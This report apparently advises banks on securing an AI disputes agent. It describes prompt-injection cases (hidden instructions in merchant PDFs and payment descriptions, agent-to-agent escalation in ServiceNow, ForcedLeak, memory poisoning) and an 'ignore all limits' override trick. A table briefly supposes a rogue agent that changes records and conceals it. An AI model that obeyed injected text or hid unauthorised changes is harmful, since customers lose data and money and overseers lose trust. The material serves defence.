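
### Instructions in the evidence

Conventional banking software stores a shop's PDF as a file and does not follow instructions written in it. In an AI agent, the program around the language model combines the bank's instructions, the customer's message, the transaction records and the PDF's text into one sequence. The model produces its next step from the whole sequence, so a sentence in the PDF can influence what the agent does.

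Developers can mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give the bank's instructions priority. But the model also has to interpret the marks, and training only makes it less likely to follow the wrong part. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) trace prompt injection to this lack of a clear mechanism for telling instructions from data. The agent cannot ignore the PDF either, because it needs the courier's record to decide the case.

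An agent that summarises a bank's internal policies may never receive a hostile document, but a disputes agent receives evidence in every contested case from a party that gains if the customer loses. Customers and strangers can also send it text through complaint messages and payment references. If an agent copies a passage from a shop's PDF into the case notes, the next agent to open the file may mistake it for the bank's own words.

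An attacker can get instructions to a bank's AI assistant by sending a customer a small payment. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness that their security company, Blue41, found at Bunq, a European online bank with over 20 million customers. They sent an account a transfer of two euro cents with instructions in the description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it also read the instructions and could be made to deliver a personalised phishing attack inside the bank's own app.

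This was a demonstration that did not change the bank's records, and the company that reported it sells protection against such attacks. But a disputes agent reads the same kind of field and has write access, and anyone who can send a payment can fill in that field.

A person who reviews the agent's work may not see the attack. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists invisible characters and lookalike letters among the ways to get instructions past a filter. An employee could open the shop's PDF, see only an ordinary delivery record and approve what the agent proposes. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use against AI agents.

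### Leaking what the agent has read

A disputes agent reads personal details and sends documents out of the bank, so someone who controls part of what it reads could also inject an instruction to try to get a customer's data into those documents.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested a similar attack with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that became a standard test for prompt injection. Its banking section has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. The researchers wrote new attacks that put instructions in the banking data to email the customer's personal details to an outsider. They counted an attack as successful if any of the requested details got out.

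The attacks succeeded about 20 percent of the time on average across six models and the original 16 tasks. Llama 4 was the most vulnerable, at 40 percent. The researchers then added 32 tasks of their own and tested GPT-4o on all 48, and the attacks succeeded around 15 percent of the time. Tasks that involved looking up account data or checking authorisation were more vulnerable than tasks that made payments. Investigating a dispute is mostly looking things up, so the average may understate the risk for a disputes agent.

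The models protected passwords much better than other data. When the attacker asked only for a password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When the attacker asked for personal details but not a password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93 percent of cases. Safety training had apparently led the models to protect passwords but not other details that can be confidential, such as addresses. But when the attacker asked for a password along with two other details, most of the models disclosed the password at least occasionally.

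The success rate against GPT-4o also rose from 12.7 to 16.8 percent when the injected text correctly named both the model and the customer, whose name a shop in a dispute already knows.

How well the defences worked depended heavily on the tasks. On the original 16, two defences stopped every attack on GPT-4o: a detector that scanned the tool results, and repeating the user's request after each tool call. On the 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack. Repeating the request lost most of its effect. The detector still blocked nearly all attacks, but it also prevented the agent from finishing much of its legitimate work. Zeng and colleagues find that researchers across financial AI have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks.

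### Current injection rates

The models in the data-leak study are now old, and the newest ones resist injection far better. Developers report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included prompt injection in its tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The results, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes, give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

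| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 percent. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, but the test comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers broke through Opus 4.5 in 33.6 percent of cases within ten attempts and in 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two tests differ, so comparing the figures gives only a rough idea of progress.

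OpenAI's reporting is narrower. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the GPT-5.5 system card covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. A model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

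That zero applies to Anthropic's own software, and the software around a model can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. A bank that builds its own program around a model can't assume it will get the lower rate.

An attack's chance of success depends just as much on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat also reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. None of these settings closely resembles a queue of merchant PDFs, so the results are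 only a rough guide for a bank.

Rival developers treat indirect prompt injection as a shared problem. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analyse a large public competition in these attacks, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government AI institutes.

At the volume a bank handles, even the lowest of these rates would let some attacks succeed. Suppose one in 100 of the fictional bank's disputes included a hostile file, or 50 a day. If 0.2 percent of them succeeded, the bank would have one successful attack about every ten days. A shop with many disputes can also try different files and learn which ones work. If the model were as vulnerable as GPT-5.6 Sol was in Gray Swan's test, about one in five attackers would succeed within 15 attempts.

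## How does one fault spread across linked accounts?

One successful attack every ten days would be a small problem for the fictional bank if each damaged only one customer's account. The losses grow when the same fault reaches other accounts, and an honest mistake can spread in most of the same ways as an attack.

A fault can spread across linked accounts in five ways. The agent's login may open every customer's file. Customers may share an account, a phone or an address. A later case may rely on a false note from an earlier one. One agent may pass bad output to another. Every case may depend on the same vendor, model or policy document.

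### The confused deputy

Several of these routes involve a weakness that security specialists call the confused deputy, in which a person gets a program with broad permissions to do something that person isn't allowed to do. The bank's system checks whether the program may take the action, but not who wanted it done.

In the 480 dollar case, the shop has no login at the bank and cannot open the customer's profile, but the agent can. Suppose the shop hides an instruction in its PDF to include the customer's other addresses in the chargeback papers, which the shop will later receive. The agent requests her profile, the bank's system returns it because the login is valid, and the agent copies the addresses into the papers. The shop then obtains data it had no right to see, even though every access check worked as designed.

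An agent can also acquire rights by accident. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful login to a company's code store. While handing over a task, the assistant leaks the login to a second agent that should have few rights. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and that agent uses the leaked login to delete a private project or make it public.

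Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, searched for similar weaknesses in financial agents. They divided these systems into layers, such as the model's reasoning, its tools and the settlement of payments. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a fault in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. They listed 12 such paths but describe some as speculative because few studies demonstrate them directly. Their material comes mostly from blockchains and automated payments, so it supports the general idea better than it supports any estimate for bank records.

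### A login that opens every file

When an agent uses a service account, a fault in one dispute can spread to any other customer, even an unrelated one. A malicious file or a mistyped account number can direct the agent to someone else's record, and the bank's system will accept the request.

An attacker who steals an agent's login doesn't need to deceive the agent. In August 2025, attackers stole logins used by Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift logged in with tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password.

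Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. From there they moved into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues, who investigated the thefts for Google, found that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

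Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own breach. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the login behind the chat could read the company's customer support cases. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent several days working out how much data there was and how the support team handled it. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August.

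The attackers bypassed the language model behind Drift and used Drift's login, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The damage depended on what each company had allowed that login to read.

The stolen text could also have given the attackers access to other systems. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted passwords and access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. A bank's dispute files would instead give a thief addresses, purchase histories and perhaps copies of identity documents, which could help him pass an identity check at another bank.

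These attackers read and exported data, and the reports don't describe changes to customer records. A stolen login with write access could do both.

### Joint owners, shared phones and reused addresses

A fault can also spread through real links between customers. Suppose a thief persuades the agent to change the phone number on a customer's file. The bank uses the same contact record for her own account and the joint account she holds with her husband, so the thief now receives security codes for both. In the joint account he finds the husband's details, which help him get into the husband's business account, where he finds a business partner's details. Each request looks like ordinary household or business administration.

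A mistake can spread through the same links. If the agent wrongly decides that the customer lied about the $480 charge, it may record her tablet as a device used for fraud. The bank's fraud software might then block her husband and daughter, who use the same tablet for their own accounts.

To see how quickly this grows, suppose that each account leads to three accounts that the fault has not yet reached:

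| Steps from the first account | Newly reached accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 |

A shared service account lets a fault reach all 2 million accounts at once, assuming one account per customer. A fault that spreads only through links between accounts would need 13 steps to reach them all, even if each account led to three new ones.

Overlapping links limit how far a fault spreads. In a family of four whose accounts all connect to each other, every account has three links, so a fault in one account reaches the other three in one step and then stops. It affects 4 accounts, compared with 40 after three steps if each account passed the fault to three new ones. But some links lead to a great many accounts. If an agent wrongly marks a large employer as a suspicious payer, it could hold up the wages of 10,000 customers in a single step.

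The total also depends heavily on the number of links per account. In three steps, a fault reaches 15 accounts if each account links to two new ones, and 85 if each links to four. The figure of three links per account is only an assumption, and a bank would have to count the links in its own records. It should look at the most connected accounts separately, since an average would hide them.

### Notes that later cases read

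The agent in the 480 dollar case might copy a sentence from the shop's PDF into the bank's notes on that shop, such as "The courier always checks the recipient's identity." A month later, another customer disputes a charge from the same shop. The agent looks up the shop's history, mistakes the sentence for the bank's finding, rejects her claim and records the rejection. When a third customer complains, the agent finds a note and an earlier decision that seem to support each other, although both are based on the shop's PDF.

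The shop doesn't need to do anything after sending the first PDF. An accidental error can build up in the same way if the agent invents the courier's identity check and later treats its own note of the check as evidence.

Some agents also store facts and summaries in a memory that they carry from one task to the next. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini that planted text in the model's long-term memory. Weeks later, the model was still giving wrong answers and doing what the attacker wanted. A bank that clears each conversation when a case closes would still have to consider what the agent had saved elsewhere.

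A flaw called ForcedLeak allowed a delayed attack of this kind in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma Security reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The flaw affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns an enquiry from a website form into a sales record. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes how an outsider could put instructions into the form. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to deal with that enquiry. The agent could then send customer data out of the company.

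The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. That score reflects how serious an attack could have been and doesn't show whether anyone carried one out.

Salesforce's repair limited where agents could send data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company restricted agents to trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that attackers could have used. Salesforce likewise told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

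This is a sensible defence against data theft, but it would help less with a disputes agent that has write access, because a false note in the shop's history never leaves the bank, and neither does a wrongful credit from one of the bank's systems to an account at the same bank.

### Agents that hand work to each other

A bank may divide a dispute among several agents, one to classify it, one to collect evidence and one to write to the customer. Suppose the first agent wrongly records a customer's 480 dollar purchase as a credit card payment. The second applies the credit card rules and gives no provisional credit, and the third sends her a letter explaining those rules. Both later agents have done their work correctly based on the wrong classification, and they may not have read her original message.

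Hostile instructions can spread the same way, reaching agents with more powerful tools. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. When a Now Assist agent cannot finish a task alone, it can look for another agent to help. Now Assist puts agents in the same channel into one team and makes them visible to each other by default, which customers may not notice.

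Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that summarised and sorted IT support tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

As this user, he submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for the agent to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator had the sorting agent process the ticket, it called in the agent that could change records. That agent copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket, where he could read it.

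This is a clear case of a confused deputy. The agents used the rights of the administrator who started the task, though the instructions came from someone with far fewer rights. Letting an agent act only with its user's rights is usually safer than giving it a service account, but it didn't help here because the user had broad rights. In a bank, a hostile shop would gain most if a senior employee opened its file.

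ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a user administrator rights. The attacks depended on tools running without a person confirming each action, and on the same team including an agent with powerful tools. AppOmni sells monitoring for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but its account is detailed enough for customers to check their own settings.

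ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes him calling the behavior alarming because it was not a bug. The problem lies in the configuration, so a bank can install every security update and still have it.

Research on how faults spread between agents is at an early stage. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies published mainly between 2022 and 2025, lists the spread of malicious information between agents as a known threat. It finds that defences for single models are well established, but research on groups of agents is still largely exploratory. Costello's test shows that an instruction can pass from one agent to another in a commercial product, but it gives no rate that a bank could use in a risk calculation.

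### One vendor, one model, one policy document

Some faults reach many cases without passing from one to the next. An employee at the fictional bank edits the disputes policy and accidentally deletes a heading. The rule against provisional credit for goods that never arrived now appears to cover every purchase. The agent reads the policy at the start of each case, so it refuses credits that customers are entitled to. A new version of the model could have a similar effect if it consistently misread courier records.

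A fault at a vendor can also reach many banks. The Salesloft Drift attackers broke into only one company and obtained credentials to access the data of hundreds of others.

Costello found a similar flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, in ServiceNow's software. New connections for AI agents used the same secret key at every customer. Anyone who had the key could pose as any user by giving that person's email address, without a password or a second login check. An outsider could pose as an administrator, start an agent and have it create a new account with full rights.

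According to AppOmni, the impersonation posed relatively little risk without the agent, mainly because an attacker could send misleading messages to support staff but could not see the replies. The agent turned those messages into changes to records. ServiceNow had shipped the same example agent to all its AI customers, and it included a tool that could create records almost anywhere in the system.

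AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and removed the agent. Companies that ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, a rating the UAE Cyber Security Council later repeated. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, classes the flaw as a program running with unnecessary privileges. The entry lists no exploitation, and Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known use by attackers.

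A bank could have limited the damage from this flaw by removing unused agents and keeping powerful tools away from the rest. Better instructions for its agent would not have prevented the flaw.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an AI agent's fault spreading through a bank's customer records. Google's report on Salesloft Drift names no bank among the victims, and Costello's tests involved IT tickets and user accounts. The Bunq demonstration involved a bank but changed no records. The incidents show that most of the routes exist in the kind of software banks buy, and two of the vendors, Salesforce and ServiceNow, also sell tools for disputes. We can't tell from these incidents how often a bank should expect such a fault.

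### The OWASP list

OWASP is an open community that publishes guidance on software security, and security reviews often start from its lists of common weaknesses. In December 2025, it released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents (OWASP, 2025). Over 100 security researchers, companies and other specialists contributed. Sotiropoulos, who helped lead the work, says those consulted included JPMorgan, ABN AMRO and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

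The table applies each risk to an invented example from a disputes team.

| OWASP risk | Example in a disputes team |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A shop's PDF redirects the agent from judging the claim to rejecting it |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses its permitted credit tool for a payment nobody claimed |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent for reading files inherits a login that can change balances |
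| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A vendor's faulty connection exposes several banks |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a harmful script it found in an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a shop influences later cases |
| Insecure communication between agents | An outsider sends a message that appears to come from the evidence agent |
| Cascading failures | One false fraud warning leads other agents to block a whole family's cards |
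| Exploitation of human trust | An employee releases a credit because the agent claims to have checked the receipt |
| Rogue agents | An agent keeps changing records outside its task and conceals it |

The list covers service accounts, poisoned notes, exchanges between agents and shared vendors. It has no separate entry for links between customers, presumably because it is meant for every industry. A bank that used only this list could examine its software thoroughly and still overlook the joint accounts and shared phone numbers that link customers in its records.

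The ten risks also overlap. BodySnatcher involved both a vendor's fault and an abuse of identity, so a bank that counted incidents by risk could count it twice. The list reflects its contributors' judgement and is not a ranking by measured frequency.

### How many cases a fault affects

The number of cases a fault affects is roughly the number of cases per day, times the number of days until someone notices, times the share of cases exposed to the fault.

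Suppose a poisoned note affects 2 percent of the fictional bank's 5,000 daily disputes and staff notice after six hours, a quarter of a day. The note would affect 5,000 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 25 cases. A fault in a policy document that the agent uses in every case would affect all 1,250 cases handled in that time. At three changes to customer records per case, staff would have 75 changes to check after the poisoned note and 3,750 after the faulty policy.

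Six hours is an optimistic assumption. At Cloudflare, 11 days passed between the intruder's first login and the warning from Salesforce and Salesloft. That was a data theft in another industry, so it isn't a forecast for a bank, but it shows how far the estimate can move:

| Share of cases exposed | Noticed after 6 hours | Noticed after 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 25 | 1,100 |
| 100 percent | 1,250 | 55,000 |

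Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result. The bank can look up how many disputes it receives, but it may not know the share exposed or the detection time until after the fault. The share could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 100 percent, and detection could take minutes or months, so the result depends mostly on these two assumptions.

How quickly staff notice a fault also affects whether the bank can correct it in time. If a faulty policy blocks provisional credits and staff notice within six hours, they can still pay every affected customer before the 10-business-day deadline. If they take three weeks to notice, the bank has already missed the deadline for the earliest cases.

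The calculation assumes that disputes arrive evenly throughout the day. If all 5,000 arrived within a 12-hour period, a six-hour fault during that period would affect twice as many disputes. The calculation also counts only new disputes. If a dispute stays open for 20 days on average, the bank has about 100,000 open at any time, and the agent could apply the faulty policy to any of those it works on before someone notices the fault.

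One affected case can harm more than one account. If each of the 25 cases spread through three steps of customer links and reached 40 accounts, the fault would reach 1,000 accounts in total. The true number would probably be lower, because some of those customers would share the same links.

The formula does not apply to a stolen login or a hijacked agent with a service account, because an attacker using either one does not have to wait for new disputes. At ten records a second, the attacker could change 216,000 accounts in six hours and all 2 million in about 56 hours.

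Copying data can take only minutes. Cloudflare's intruder finished the export in about three minutes, so an alarm six hours after it began would have come too late. But the intruder had already spent more than four days looking around with the stolen login, and an alarm six hours after the first login could have prevented the theft.

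## What should the agent be allowed to read and change?

The fictional bank's disputes agent can change the records of 2 million customers only because the bank gave its login that much access. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. Least privilege is difficult to apply to a general assistant, because nobody knows in advance what its user will ask for. But a disputes agent does the same few things every day, so a bank can specify most of its permissions beforehand.

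### Narrow tools

A tool called "update record" lets an agent change any field of any customer's record to any value. The bank could replace it with single-purpose tools such as "open dispute", "block card" and "give provisional credit". The credit tool needs only a case number, because the bank's program can look up the account and the amount. The agent then can't enter the wrong account or type $4,800 instead of $480. The program can also refuse a second credit for the same case, so an agent that tries again because it didn't receive a reply won't pay the customer twice.

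The bank still has to link the case to the right customer. If the agent chooses the customer, it may pick someone else with the same name, and every later tool will then act on the wrong account. In the 480 dollar case, the customer has logged in to the bank's app, so before the agent reads anything, ordinary code can open the case in her name and attach the payment she selected.

The table shows permissions the fictional bank might set. They limit the agent by row (whose record it can open), by field (which items in the record) and by amount.

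| Action | Access | Limits that the bank's systems enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Look up payments | Read | This customer's payments on this card in the past 12 months |
| Look up the customer | Read | Name, addresses and account type, but no identity numbers or other accounts |
| Open a dispute | Write | One case per payment, with the amount copied from the payment record |
| Classify the dispute | Write | One type from a fixed list |
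| Block the card | Write | Only the card in the dispute, with no power to unblock it |
| Give a provisional credit | Write | Only the debited account, once, up to the disputed amount |
| Add evidence | Write | New documents only, with no power to edit or delete old ones |
| File the chargeback | Send outside the bank | Only this payment, with documents from an approved list |
| Record the outcome | Write | One outcome from a fixed list, with written reasons |
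| Take back the credit | Write | Only the amount credited in this case, and only together with the notice to the customer |
| Change a phone number or address | None | A separate process handles these changes |

The restriction in the last row doesn't hinder the agent, because no dispute requires a new phone number, and it closes the route a thief could take from one customer's file to her husband's accounts. The one above it prevents the bank from reversing a credit without telling the customer. Some of these actions should also wait for a person's approval.

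The bank has to enforce the limits in its own systems. If it only writes them into the agent's instructions, an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore them. Gasmi and colleagues give the example of a banking agent whose instructions cap transfers at 10,000 dollars. An attacker can tell the agent to ignore all limits, or add a setting called "override_limit" to the tool call. Neither trick works if the payment system checks the amount itself and rejects settings it doesn't recognise.

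Changing how the model connects to its tools does not replace these checks. Gasmi and colleagues ran 3,250 attack scenarios against two common types of connection. The attacks succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with function calling, where developers build each connection for a particular platform, and 62.59 percent of the time with the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard.

### A credential for one case

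Narrow tools offer limited protection if the login they use can access every account. A credential limited to one customer's case lets the bank's systems reject requests for other customers' records, even if an attacker has completely deceived the agent.

When the customer submits her complaint, a conventional program opens a case and issues a digital key for it. The key specifies the agent, the customer, the case and the permitted actions. The software around the agent attaches the key to every tool call, and the bank's systems check that the request matches it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar limit for a shop's customer service chatbot, so that it can't open another customer's data during a session.

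A dispute can stay open for 90 days, which is too long for a key to remain valid. The program could instead issue a new 30-minute key whenever there is work to do, and stop issuing keys when the case closes. If each dispute needs half an hour of the agent's time in total, and the work is spread evenly over the day, about 100 keys would be valid at any moment (5,000 × 0.5 ÷ 24). A thief who copied all of them would reach roughly 100 customers instead of 2 million. At Cloudflare, the intruder first used the stolen login five days before exporting the data, so a 30-minute key would have expired long before the export unless the intruder could renew it.

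The program that issues the keys is a valuable target because anyone who controls it can create a key for any customer. But it is easier to defend than an agent. It is conventional software that doesn't act on the wording of messages or merchant PDFs, so prompt injection doesn't work on it.

Each agent also needs its own identity. The bank can then deny an agent that classifies disputes access to the credit tool, and can switch that agent off without stopping the others. If several agents share a login, the bank can't tell from its records which of them changed a balance.

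### Proving for whom the agent acts

A key that identifies the agent doesn't show who authorised the work. Many online services handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program to use another service on her behalf without giving it her password. The program receives a token that sets out what it may do. The keys stolen from Drift were OAuth tokens, so using the standard doesn't protect a company that grants its tokens too much access.

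It is unclear whether a disputes agent acts for the customer or for the employee handling the case. The customer asked for the investigation but has no right to credit her own account. The employee may have far more access than the case requires. In Costello's test at ServiceNow, agents leaked a confidential ticket because they were using an administrator's rights. A safer access token would allow only actions that the employee and the agent are both permitted to take and that fall within the case. For example, if the employee may open any account, the agent may credit only disputed payments, and the case covers one customer, the token would allow one credit to that customer.

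The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this question but has not yet produced practical guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. Besides OAuth, the draft lists SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities, and Next Generation Access Control, which sets detailed access rules based on the attributes of users and data and has built-in delegation.

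Much of the draft by Booth and colleagues consists of open questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to link its identity to the person who approved the action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The first stage of the project would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

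NIST took comments until 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. For now, a bank has to combine the existing standards itself.

### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

If the agent's credential works for only one case, malicious instructions in a PDF can't affect other cases, but they can still mislead the agent within that case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees, all of which restrict what the agent can do. The table applies these designs to disputes.

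| Design | How it could work in a dispute | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the customer's message into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the shop's PDF | Change the content of a planned call, such as the reasons for a decision |
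| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads the PDF, while another reads the PDF but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a short program for the case, which then processes the documents | Change the values the program handles |
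| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message once the agent has chosen an action | Influence that first choice |

The bank could have a model with no tools read the shop's PDF and answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the courier's record includes a house number. The model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so a hidden instruction to send the shop the customer's other addresses would fail. A hidden instruction could still cause a false "yes", but a dishonest shop could get the same answer by forging the courier's record, so the hidden instruction gives it little extra power.

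Information-flow control adds a check on where data came from. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "untrusted" for the shop's PDF or "secret" for the customer's balance, and anything the software derives from that data inherits the label. Ordinary code checks the labels before a tool call runs. The credit tool could reject an amount taken from a PDF, and the tool that files chargebacks could reject anything derived from the balance.

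*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL as a leading defence of this type. CaMeL combines labels with two of the designs in the table. One model turns the user's request into a program without reading untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels, and a second model without tools reads any untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. It stores untrusted data where the main model can pass it along without reading it, and reveals parts of it only when the task requires.

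### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues measured the first four agents in the table, and Garby and colleagues measured the other three, including CaMeL, which they ran themselves. Both teams used the banking section of AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 |
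| Ordinary agent with label checks, GPT-4o | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 7 |
| FIDES with label checks, GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL without label checks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with label checks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI with label checks, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The label checks stopped every attack on FIDES and CaMeL, but with the checks in place both systems failed about half the tasks or more. These failure rates are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5 percent of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 64 percent. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, and its attack figures exclude them.

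A disputes agent might lose less useful work than the benchmark's agent did. Many of the benchmark's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Once FIDES has read the file, its checks block the payment by design. A disputes agent should never take orders from a shop's PDF, so a bank can block those orders without losing useful work. The agent does need facts from the PDF to decide the case. FIDES can restrict a model's answers to yes or no for this purpose, but Costa and colleagues left that feature out of the benchmark runs, so the 52.5 percent doesn't show how well the feature would work.

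RANDORI, Garby and colleagues' own agent, tries out its program on invented data before running it on the real records. When it writes the program, it can also approve specific untrusted data for a specific use. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, these approvals raised the share of tasks it completed from 62.5 percent to 75 percent.

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, which required the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can identify a file as external, but they can't establish whether it is genuine. A forged courier record would cause the same problem in a dispute.

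Label tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues show how a program running under CaMeL could reveal whether a customer's balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL blocks an email that depends directly on the balance. But the program can create a marker that reads "rich" and change it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the marker unchanged, so the marker never gets the "secret" label, and CaMeL lets through an email that depends on it. Garby and colleagues used a computer-checked proof to rule out leaks of this kind in the system that runs RANDORI.

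Defences have further drawbacks on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in shopping, software work and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. All 60 require the agent to change its plan along the way, whereas only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Almost all the defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks.

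Two of the filters that scan text for attacks cut the number of completed tasks to nearly zero. They did not reliably distinguish an attack from a helpful instruction, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. Defences against prompt injection, including filters, can also fail once attackers adapt to them, according to a 2026 conference paper cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026).

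Another system in Li and colleagues' test, Progent, generates a least-privilege policy from each user's request, as *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) explains. It did much worse with more tools to choose from, because accurate permissions are hard to assign across a large set. A bank can avoid some of this difficulty by writing the permissions itself for a dozen dispute tools. It also knows most of the points where a dispute can take a different course, so it can plan for them.

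### Putting the policy into a fixed procedure

Luo, Chen and colleagues at the Canadian bank BMO have built a system that does this planning (*STAGE*, 2026). It turns a bank's written policy into a flowchart that ordinary code follows. The usual approach puts the whole policy into the agent's instructions and relies on the agent to keep track of its place in the procedure.

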